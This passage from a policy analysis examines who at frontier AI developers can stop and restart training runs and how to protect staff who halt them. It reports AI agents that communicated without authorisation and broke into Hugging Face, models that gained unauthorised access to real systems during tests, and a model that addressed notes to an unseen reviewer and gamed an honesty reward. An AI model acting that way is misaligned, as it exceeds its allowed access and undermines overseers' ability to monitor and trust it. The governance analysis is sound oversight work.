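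Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the decision of 27 June, which is the clearest failure of stop authority in the case. The alert worked, and the responders correctly identified its source but judged the problem tolerable. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but an obvious one is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so strange activity would have stood out less.

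It is less clear that stopping the test that day would have prevented the break-in. If the staff had fixed the immediate fault and restarted the test two days later, as happened in July, the result might have been the same. A stop in late May had a better chance of preventing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that severe unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Stopping that run early might have kept the model from learning this behaviour.

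The restart on 7 July looks like the worst decision of the three, because the company had already gone through the disruption of a stop and gained little from it. The leaders had good evidence that their staff had repaired the broken service. But they did not ask, or did not find out, what the agents had been using it for, although the staff who responded on 27 June had known about the message board eight days before the leaders opened their own investigation. It is not public who approved the restart.

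Stopping everything also took longer than the table suggests. By 23 July, OpenAI had received reports that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more copy from the same family, which staff had missed because it was getting little traffic. To stop a model completely, a person with the authority to do so also needs a complete list of where it is running.

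Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signs. Hindsight makes the May and June signs look clearer than they were, since a large developer must see many odd events that lead nowhere. That is a reason to decide in advance what staff should do when they are unsure.

### Stopping by default

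OpenAI's 30-minute rule for on-call staff is a *default-to-stop* rule. Like Toyota's cord, it sets a short deadline, and staff should pause the activity unless they can show by then that the alert is false.

The rule changes what staff have to prove. Suppose pausing a run for a day costs $2 million, and letting a real problem continue for that day would do $400 million of damage on average. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2/400, or 0.5 percent. Staff who stopped only when they thought the alarm was probably real would be using a threshold of 50 percent, which is a hundred times too high.

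Read literally, the rule would have required a pause on 27 June, because the alert was not false. But the rule covers only the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff might not have put this alert in the top category. A developer should state plainly that a "real but probably harmless" alert is a reason to pause, because tired staff will otherwise treat it as false.

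OpenAI says it expects the teams to pause the activity, so a person still has to do it, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic. If nobody answers the alert, the activity could continue. OpenAI says it is building a system to end tests when on-call staff do not respond quickly, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

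Speed is the other weakness. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule it out, so an agent might have an hour to act. That would have been fast enough in July. OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an hour-long response would be too slow for an agent that needs only 29 minutes. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. When software stops the task first, the person's main job is to decide whether it may start again.

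Stopping a run by default can waste a lot of training time if the alarms are poor. Suppose a run sets off 20 top-priority alerts a month, staff clear half of them in time, and each of the others stops the run for eight hours. The run loses 80 of the month's roughly 720 hours, or 11 percent. Better monitoring would reduce that loss, but monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20 percent as much as the work they monitor.

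### The pauses that followed

After the incident, OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume separately. Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks.

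OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer. On 26 August it wrote that this run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. On 28 August it restarted the run while still holding back some smaller experiments. It announced the restart four days later, explaining that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not name a test that the run had passed or the person who judged that it had passed. The evidence may have been good, but OpenAI gave outsiders no way to tell what had changed between 26 and 28 August.

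Anthropic slowed its own work several times in 2026. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the tasks. Stopping during training lets a developer that catches a bad habit early go back to a model that never had it.

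In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Staff had found tasks that rewarded cheating, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. They rebuilt the review process and required a new certificate for every repaired task before it could enter another run. Despite later trouble with dismissed flags, this is the most detailed public example of a restart rule at an AI developer.

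That summer, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It paused outside tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios the training pauses were meant to give the company time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where models work. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

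The latest slowdown came before a run had started. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

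Outsiders can't easily check how much a pause like this slows a developer down. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only for show. Both points are speculation, but Anthropic could easily settle the first by publishing its original schedule.

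### Who decided

| Slowdown in 2026 | Length | Who decided, as far as the public knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic discards part of a training run (February) | Three days of training lost | Not stated |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training tasks (April) | About a month | Not stated |
| Anthropic moves staff to security work (from April) | Until each team met set criteria, for most by early summer | The security team directed the effort |
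| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Not stated |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Not stated |
| Anthropic pauses riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Not stated |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (announced 30 November) | At least six weeks | Not stated; Amodei wrote "we" |

The security effort is the only case where a company said who was in charge. Anthropic reports that its security team directed the whole company towards stronger defences, and that this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning. This is considerable power for a security team, but Anthropic has not reported whether the team first needed the chief executive's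 approval.

Senior executives presumably approved the larger pauses, since Altman and Amodei discussed them publicly as their companies' own choices. If so, the pauses are good evidence that leaders will give up weeks of training when they are worried, but not that anyone could have stopped the runs against the leaders' wishes. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop building AI altogether if "we" came to believe that nobody could do it safely, and here too it matters a great deal who "we" includes.

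OpenAI says its revised incident plan will make clear who can pause or end an activity and who can approve a restart. It has not published the names of those roles.

### One person to stop, two to restart

The natural solution is to let one person stop a training run but require two people to agree to restart it. Requiring several people to agree to a stop would delay it when minutes matter. But a stop, like a veto, does little good if a manager can quickly lift it.

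The authority to stop a training run might be needed when an on-call engineer sees at 2 a.m. that a model in training is opening files unrelated to its task.

1. She stops the run with one command. The system saves the model and the logs, and blocks every other job that uses the same model, its copies or models derived from it.
2. Within an hour she writes down what she saw. She doesn't have to explain it.
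3. The head of the training team investigates, repairs the fault and signs a statement describing the repair.
4. A reviewer from safety or security, who reports to a different executive, reads the logs herself. She signs only if she can explain what the model was doing and why the repair deals with it.
5. The software that starts training jobs refuses to run the model until it has both signatures.

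The two signers should come from different reporting lines because the head of training has a schedule to keep, and so does everyone who works for him. People in the second line may also know things that those in the first do not. On 7 July, OpenAI's leaders knew that the service was working again, while other staff knew about the message board. A reviewer who had to explain what the agents had been doing would have had a reason to ask those staff.

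Blocking copies also prevents a manager who can't restart the run from getting around the rule by starting a "new" run from yesterday's checkpoint.

The two signers should probably have to answer the stopping engineer's note in writing and let her reply, but the restart should not depend on her agreement. There is a case for making her one of the signers, since she knows best what worried her, and the steelworkers' definition similarly lets work resume only when the workers are satisfied too. But this would turn a quick, easy stop into a personal veto and put her under pressure for as long as the run stayed down.

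Requiring a second signature means that more safe restarts are refused, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 stops, the problem is still there when the training team asks to restart. Each signer, working alone, misses a remaining problem 20 percent of the time and wrongly refuses a safe restart 10 percent of the time. The second signer is moderately dependent on the first, so by the nuclear engineers' formula the second misses about 31 percent of the problems the first missed. Their wrongful refusals are independent.

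| Per 100 stops | One signature | Two signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe restarts | 4 | 1.3 |
| Safe restarts wrongly refused | 8 | 15 |

If each wrongful refusal costs three more days at $2 million a day, the seven extra refusals cost about $43 million. If the second signature takes four hours to get, the wait adds another $33 million over 100 stops. The second signature prevents 2.7 unsafe restarts for this total of about $76 million, so it is worth having if an unsafe restart causes more than about $28 million in damage on average. Another incident like July's could easily cause that much, but a run that merely produces a worse model might not. A developer could therefore require one signature for small experiments and two for its most capable models, or for any model with access to tools.

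Letting any one person stop a run also risks leaving the decision to the most nervous person. Suppose 30 people have the power, and each wrongly stops the run once every two years. That makes 15 wrongful stops a year. If each lasts a day, the run loses about 4 percent of the year. If each lasts a week because the signers are busy, it loses 29 percent. Cutting the list to ten people would reduce wrongful stops, but it risks nobody on the list seeing the next alert. Restarting quickly saves more time and leaves the power with everyone who might need it.

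A strict restart rule could also lead to fewer stops if it makes restarts slow. An engineer who knows that her stop will idle the company's largest run for a week will want to be very sure before she acts, even if nobody would punish her for a mistake. Toyota's workers can pull the cord over a small doubt because a leader comes at once. A developer should respond quickly too, with a signer from each line on call day and night, a qualified deputy for each signer, and a target of restarting within a few hours in simple cases such as a broken monitor.

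The harder cases are when the two signers disagree. If the run stays stopped until they agree, the more cautious signer always gets their way. If the dispute goes to the chief executive, he can end any stop, because both signers ultimately report to him. The design protects well against a hurried project team and against people who don't know what their colleagues have seen, but not against a chief executive determined to continue. If he has the final say, he should at least have to sign in place of the person who refused, give his reasons in writing, and send them to the board before the run restarts.

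## Protecting the people who say no

An engineer who stops a training run still works for the people who wanted it to continue. A good restart rule prevents them from overruling her immediately, but they decide her pay, her next project and whether she keeps her job. If she expects stopping a run to hurt her career, she will wait for stronger evidence than she should.

*Retaliation* is any harm to a person's job, pay, prospects or reputation because she objected, reported a problem or stopped work. Dismissal is the most visible form. A manager can also pass her over for promotion, or stop inviting her to the meetings where she would hear about problems, which harms her career and weakens her veto. Staff at AI developers receive much of their pay as equity (shares, or rights to shares, that they earn over several years), so dismissal can cost them far more than a salary. Few companies train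 frontier models, so a few private conversations between executives could shut someone out of most of the industry. Kodama and Chen note that the European Union's code of practice also counts negative evaluations and a hostile workplace as retaliation.

Most disputes are about whether a company dismissed someone because they objected. Companies rarely record that as the reason, and some people who object also break rules or do poor work.

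### Reporting a violation and using a power

Most whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing without being assigned to, such as an accountant who discovers and reports that her employer has hidden test results from a regulator. It is poorly suited to a safety officer who halts a training run, because she is using a power that the company gave her.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that American laws for private-sector workers generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. A dangerous training run may not break any law. The person reporting usually also needs a reasonable belief that something is wrong. In the earlier example of an alert during training, pausing was worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem exceeded 0.5 percent. An officer who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that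 the alert is real should therefore pause the run, but she might struggle to persuade a court that she reasonably believed something was wrong.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect disclosures, so they may not protect an employee who halts a run. A developer can help by requiring a short written report to a senior manager after every halt, because the report is a disclosure even if the halt is not. American courts have also sometimes refused protection to employees who reported problems as part of their normal duties, and nearly everything a safety officer reports falls within those duties. California's general whistleblower law protects disclosures even when making them is part of the employee's job.

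The accountant may make only one report in her career, while the officer may stop several runs a year. The officer's managers can retaliate slowly, with a smaller budget one year and a missed promotion the next, so no single decision has to look like a punishment.

### What happens to people who object

The best-known evidence is in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), which traces how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, and in 10 of those cases the employee stayed anonymous. Of the 17 whose names came out, 14 lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

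That is a very small sample. An early version of the paper, quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), also uses the word "alleged" for the whistleblowers' accounts of retaliation. The sample includes only people who spoke up, and those who expected the worst treatment presumably kept quiet, which would make the true risk higher than it looks. But exposing a huge fraud probably provokes more anger than most objections do.

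The same research also looked at auditors, whose position is closer to a safety officer's because their job is to check. Auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year in half of the cases, compared with about 15 percent when the fraud came out in some other way. Dyck and colleagues found no reliable sign that the auditors who spoke up won new clients to make up for the loss.

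Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them. About 16 percent reported harassment, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation.

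Their later careers went better than this suggests. Among 89 people whose careers the researchers could follow online, the average whistleblower found work within about a year, and 52 percent of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. Whistleblowers' incomes were 7 to 9 percent lower than those of similar colleagues at the same companies, even ten years later. But the researchers estimated each person's income from the neighbourhood median, so they would miss a large pay cut if the whistleblower didn't move.

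The result is only partly reassuring for AI developers. About eight years after suing, 42 percent of the whistleblowers worked in a different industry. Someone who has specialised in testing frontier models would have to give up much of that expertise to change industries. The whistleblowers could also expect an average reward of about $140,000, which more than covered the typical loss, but nobody pays a reward for stopping a training run.

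Surveys of ordinary workplaces find much less retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, according to the CFA Institute, 22 percent of American workers who had reported wrongdoing said they experienced retaliation. Most such reports presumably never reach a court, which would explain why the rate is lower than among people who sued. Of those who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, 46 percent gave fear of retaliation as a reason. The survey is old, and no comparable figures exist for AI developers.

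Employees who complain to the American government about retaliation seldom win. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, investigates complaints under more than 20 laws. ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013) reports that in the 2012 fiscal year the agency dismissed 1,665 complaints, while 565 were withdrawn and 405 were settled. An earlier government audit of three of these laws found that only 2 percent of complaints had succeeded on their merits.

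The same audit found that about 80 percent of the investigations fell short on at least one essential step, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*, so their outcome doesn't show that the other 98 percent were groundless. The workload has grown since then, with OSHA completing 3,649 cases in the 2023 fiscal year, a quarter more than in 2018. A budget proposal for 2027 would leave it with 76 whistleblower staff to handle workplace-safety cases, about 67 percent of the present number, JD Supra reports.

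Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers filed more safety complaints after large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Regulators also found more violations, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. These studies suggest that a developer that wants people to speak up should reduce what they stand to lose, and should not rely on a rule against retaliation that carries weak penalties.

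### Protection that comes with a job

Some laws protect the holder of a particular post. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal information. An organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing this work. It may still dismiss her for other reasons, so it could evade the rule by finding one to cite.

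In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company dismissed its data protection officer and said it was outsourcing the work in a reorganisation. German law is stricter than the GDPR and allows such a dismissal only for a serious reason, whatever the motive. The EU's Court of Justice held that countries may add this protection, provided that companies can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary skills or does the job badly. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a company had removed an officer who also chaired the council representing its employees. The court held that an officer may not hold a second role in which he decides why and how the company processes personal data, and left the German courts to judge whether chairing the council was such a role. The principle is sensible, but an employer could abuse it by giving an officer a conflicting duty and then removing her because of the conflict.

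In the EU, the Capital Requirements Directive (2013) bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, and she must be able to go to that board directly. Management therefore has to persuade people outside its own ranks, whatever reason it gives. But a board that is tired of her warnings can approve her removal. Her resignation needs no approval, so a chief executive could also make the job miserable enough that she quits, perhaps with a generous payment and a friendly joint statement.

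A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.7, protects American nuclear workers based on what they do, regardless of their position. It forbids nuclear plant operators and their contractors from punishing employees for raising safety concerns with the employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It also protects a worker who refuses to take part in something unlawful, once she has told the employer why it is unlawful. This right to refuse is closer to stop authority than the right to report is, but it covers only illegal acts. The Commission can fine an operator or suspend its licence, so an employer that retaliates risks more than paying one worker's lost wages.

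The rule doesn't protect anyone from dismissal for legitimate reasons. An employer can build up a file of a worker's late reports and minor errors, or include her in a round of redundancies, and she then has to dispute its motives without her income. OSHA completed 43 cases under the nuclear workers' statute in 2018 and 16 in 2023. The fall might mean either that employers are behaving better or that workers expect less from complaining.

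### What happened at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the unapproved GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. After press reports about the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not do so. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from the agreement.

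The episode shows that an employer can still pressure people who have left. A researcher with $2 million at stake also has a strong reason to avoid criticizing the company in her last year there, since she knows what she will have to sign. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

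OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 is harder to judge. He said in a podcast interview that June that he had written a memo calling the company's protection against theft by foreign states badly inadequate, and had shared it with some directors after a security incident. He says he received a warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, because he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comments. Aschenbrenner says that he had removed the sensitive parts, that colleagues often shared such documents, and that the company told him it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

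Both sides agree that he wrote the memo and shared the document. They disagree about whether the memo influenced the decision, and there is little public evidence either way. Even if he broke a rule, the memo could have made the punishment harsher. A legal test based only on whether he broke the rule would not detect that.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the accusation is true. OpenAI's other staff can't tell either, and some may become more cautious about objecting even if the company acted properly. An investigation by someone outside management,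 with at least its conclusion published, would have helped both sides.

### Whom the new laws protect

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also accept anonymous internal reports and update the employee monthly on what they are doing about the problem.

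The special protection covers only employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing these risks. That should include a safety officer with stop authority, but it excludes a programmer on another team who notices the same danger, and staff in London or New York. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so a child-safety objection like the one at OpenAI would probably not qualify.

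Other employees in California can use the general law if they reasonably believe that their employer is breaking a statute. This includes breaches of a large developer's published framework, because SB 53 makes the framework binding. If the framework requires two signatures to restart a stopped run and a manager restarts it with only one, any employee in California could report a breach of the law without having to show that the run was dangerous. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

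The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, protecting current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A successful claimant could get her job back with double back pay. She would need to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation, which would help in a case like Aschenbrenner's, where the company had another reason.

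The bill is still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers would still have to agree on a final text, so adding the amendment to one version would not guarantee that it became law.

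Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several gaps. They work with organisations that campaign for AI whistleblowers, and their points about the bill's text can be checked against it. The most important gap for a safety officer is that the bill does not protect a refusal to obey. She has a case if her manager dismisses her for reporting a fault, but she may not have one if he dismisses her for refusing to sign the restart. A nuclear worker dismissed for refusing to break the law would have a case.

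The bill also protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but an employer could hold one meeting about the problem and argue that it had responded. The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts have not settled whether an employee who wins can recover unvested shares. Outside researchers who test a developer's model get no clear protection when they criticise the developer, since they don't work for it. Staff on work visas could still lose their right to stay in the country. The bill has no fine for retaliation, whereas Gitau and colleagues propose one of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue. That seems much more likely to deter a rich company than double back pay, especially given what Johnson and colleagues found about penalties.

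### Anthropic's policy

In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a new version of its policy on retaliation and on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published the document on 24 March. Anthropic says the new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is a good idea because employees who are unsure can ask without accusing anybody.

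AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI did its analysis. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's system. The policy also appears to cover outside evaluators, whom the federal bill leaves out.

Such a policy can protect an employee only when she reports someone for breaking a rule. Since April, the Responsible Scaling Policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, which makes those pauses optional. A manager who overrules an engineer's decision to stop a run may therefore have broken no rule, and she would have nothing to report. Anthropic could fix this by writing the power to stop a run, and the conditions for restarting it, into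 the policy. But the rules also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in under five months.

### A contract for a stop officer

The law only partly protects a person who uses stop authority, so a developer would have to put the remaining protections in that person's contract. The table assumes one officer who can stop any training run and whose signature the company needs to restart it. It lists six protections and how a determined chief executive or a bad officer could abuse each one.

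| Protection | What a determined chief executive could do | What a bad officer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One four-year term, with no renewal | Wait, then press for a more obliging successor | Do the job badly for four years |
| Removal only by the board, with published reasons | Take away her staff and largest runs until she resigns | Stop runs to win unrelated arguments, knowing that directors dislike public fights |
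| Pay and equity that do not depend on launches | Hint at a lucrative job after her term | Stop runs carelessly, because delay costs her nothing |
| Guaranteed severance | Pay it | Provoke her own dismissal |
| A lawyer of her choice, at the company's expense | Withhold documents from the lawyer as confidential | Run up bills over ordinary office disputes |
| Outside review of later career decisions | Quietly discourage other companies from hiring her | Blame every missed promotion on an old stop |

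A renewable term would be worse than a single one, because the veto holder would spend its last year hoping for the chief executive's support. Four years is also a long time for a chief executive in such a competitive industry to wait for her to leave. The board's safety committee should appoint her successor, preferably several months before her term ends, so that the chief executive doesn't make the choice.

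If the chief executive wants to cut the veto holder's staff, restrict her access to logs or move a frontier run outside her authority, he should need the same board vote as he would to remove her, and should have to publish the same kind of reasons. Otherwise he can leave her with the title and nothing to do. She should be able to publish a reply, with only genuine security details removed.

When the board decides whether to remove an officer, it should ask what she knew when she acted and whether a competent person could have stopped the run on that evidence. It can't judge her by the number of false alarms, because at the 0.5 percent threshold she could be wrong about 199 stops in 200 and still be doing her job properly. A single honest mistake should never be enough to remove her, but the board should remove an officer who repeatedly stops one team's runs on evidence that she ignores elsewhere,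 or who stops a run during a quarrel over her budget.

A promise about future pay doesn't address shares the veto holder already owns. If she has $5 million in the company's shares, a launch that raises their price by 4 percent earns her $200,000. The company could buy her shares at a recent independent valuation when she takes the post and then pay her in cash, at a rate linked to the salaries of comparable executives. It should also bar her from taking another job there for a year or two after her term, so that nobody can offer her one as a reward, and her pay should compensate her for that restriction. She should not trade shares in rivals or suppliers either, because she would know before the market did that she was about to halt a large run.

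Severance for a veto holder should roughly match what she would lose if dismissed. Suppose dismissal would cost her $400,000 a year for three years, or $1.2 million, and she thinks stopping a particular run adds 25 percentage points to her chance of dismissal. Stopping it then costs her an expected $300,000. Severance of $1.2 million removes that cost. Severance of $4 million would turn it into an expected gain of $700,000, which is a poor incentive for someone with the power to stop runs. The company should pay whether it dismisses her or she resigns after it has taken away most of her role, unless an independent arbitrator finds serious misconduct. It should not ask her to stay silent in return.

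For a large developer, though, $1.2 million is less than the cost of pausing a run for one day in the earlier example, and a chief executive in a hurry would pay it. Severance protects the officer's finances but does little to protect her decision, so the contract also needs a term that keeps her stop in force if she is removed. The run then stays paused until her successor, or a deputy whom the board has already approved, has read the evidence and signed off on restarting it. With this term, the chief executive gains much less by removing her.

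She will need legal advice before a crisis. Kodama and Chen recommend that staff consult a lawyer before making a disclosure, to help ensure that it is legally protected. The company could deposit a fixed sum each year with a law firm she chooses, clear one of the firm's lawyers in advance to see confidential material, and limit the work to disputes about her role. Because the sum is fixed and deposited in advance, the company can't cut off the money and her spending is limited.

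Gitau and colleagues suggest that the law should presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help with sudden dismissals, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91. For three years after an officer's term, if she still works for the company, an outside reviewer could check for delayed retaliation by comparing her pay, ratings and promotions with those of colleagues who had similar records. The comparison would also protect the company against an unfounded retaliation claim from an officer who would not have been promoted anyway.

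No contract with one developer can stop its executives from speaking privately to friends at another. The company can promise an agreed written reference and discipline anyone it catches giving a different one in private, but it will rarely catch anyone. This is probably the weakest part of the package, and the best remedy may be higher severance for people whose skills only a few companies want.

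On-call engineers who can also stop a run do not need all this. A developer could protect them by forbidding managers to count stops against anyone in performance reviews, and by requiring approval from someone outside the team for any dismissal within a year of a stop.

All six protections also depend on a board that can refuse the chief executive. At Meta, whose directors Mark Zuckerberg can replace, a board vote would add little. Before an officer's removal took effect, the company would have to give its reasons to someone Zuckerberg cannot replace, such as a regulator.

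## Who should hold the power to stop

A good contract can protect a person who stops a training run, but the developer still has to choose that person. They need to understand what the model can do and be able to act before harm happens. They should also gain nothing from going ahead, be accountable both for stopping needlessly and for failing to stop when necessary, and be able to keep their job after saying no. Nobody inside or outside a frontier developer meets all of these conditions, so the best choice depends on the decision being made.

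### The chief executive

A chief executive can order any test and question any employee, so he can learn more than anyone else about the danger of a model and the downsides of delaying it. He can act within minutes, and if he gets it wrong, everyone knows whom to blame. No employee can overrule his decision to stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lacks independence. Karpf (2026) raised this problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. Anthropic was then winning the AI race, preparing to go public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

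The delay in pretraining that Amodei announced two months later is good evidence that a chief executive with a lot of money at stake can still slow down. But it is one decision by one person, and his successor might choose differently. A chief executive should be able to stop anything, since he has little reason to overuse the power. But he should not be the only person who can, or be free to lift everyone else's stops.

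### A senior safety officer

An officer who works on safety full time can read the raw test results herself and act within hours. She signs her objections, so she is answerable for them. Her contract has to guarantee her independence and tenure.

A chief executive might complain that the person holding the veto would have much of his power without his responsibilities, since she doesn't have to pay the staff or explain to customers why a product is late. It would be better to limit her veto to stated dangers and let him appeal to a body he doesn't control than to ask her to weigh revenue against safety, because the company already has plenty of people who think about revenue.

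A large developer may need several such officers, because few people can judge every kind of danger.

### A board committee

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They examined the unusual structures that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had designed for themselves and concluded that these were full of conflicts.

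The main advantage of requiring a committee by law is that the company cannot dissolve it, as it could a voluntary one. Directors also have some independence from the chief executive, whom they can dismiss, and they already owe legal duties that courts can enforce. But they oversee the company only part-time, so they are slower and less well informed than a safety officer.

Fan and Nguyen's own description of startups suggests why a committee might still fail. Startup investors usually ask for board seats, and those who control the board can influence who runs the company. Fan and Nguyen cite one case in which a venture capital firm held more than 65 percent of a startup's shares and controlled its board. Directors from such a firm would have a strong interest in the launches they were supposed to review.

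A law could deal with this by specifying who may sit on the committee, for example by requiring that a majority of members own no shares in the company and do not work for an investor or large customer. It would also have to cover more than startups, or it would not apply to Google DeepMind and Meta.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems fair as long as the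 accord is voluntary. Board oversight also need not include the power to block a release.

### Outside trustees and ethics boards

A developer could give the power to people outside the company. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe a board that could be a separate legal entity with a contract to review the company's work. It could examine planned releases, commission outside tests and report to the directors, and it might be able to veto or delay a deployment. Companies do sometimes accept binding decisions from outsiders, as Meta does from its Oversight Board on Facebook and Instagram content.

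Outsiders without shares are the most independent candidates considered so far, but they know less than employees and take longer to act. Outside bodies have also tended not to last. Google closed an outside advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The resignations warned the public but left Axon with fewer critics to consult.

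A stronger contract could stop a company from ignoring or closing its ethics board, but it would then be less clear who could correct the board's mistakes. Under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023, members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and choose their successors. If trustees like these could veto releases and blocked useful models year after year, voters could not remove them, and shareholders could do so only by changing the trust's rules.

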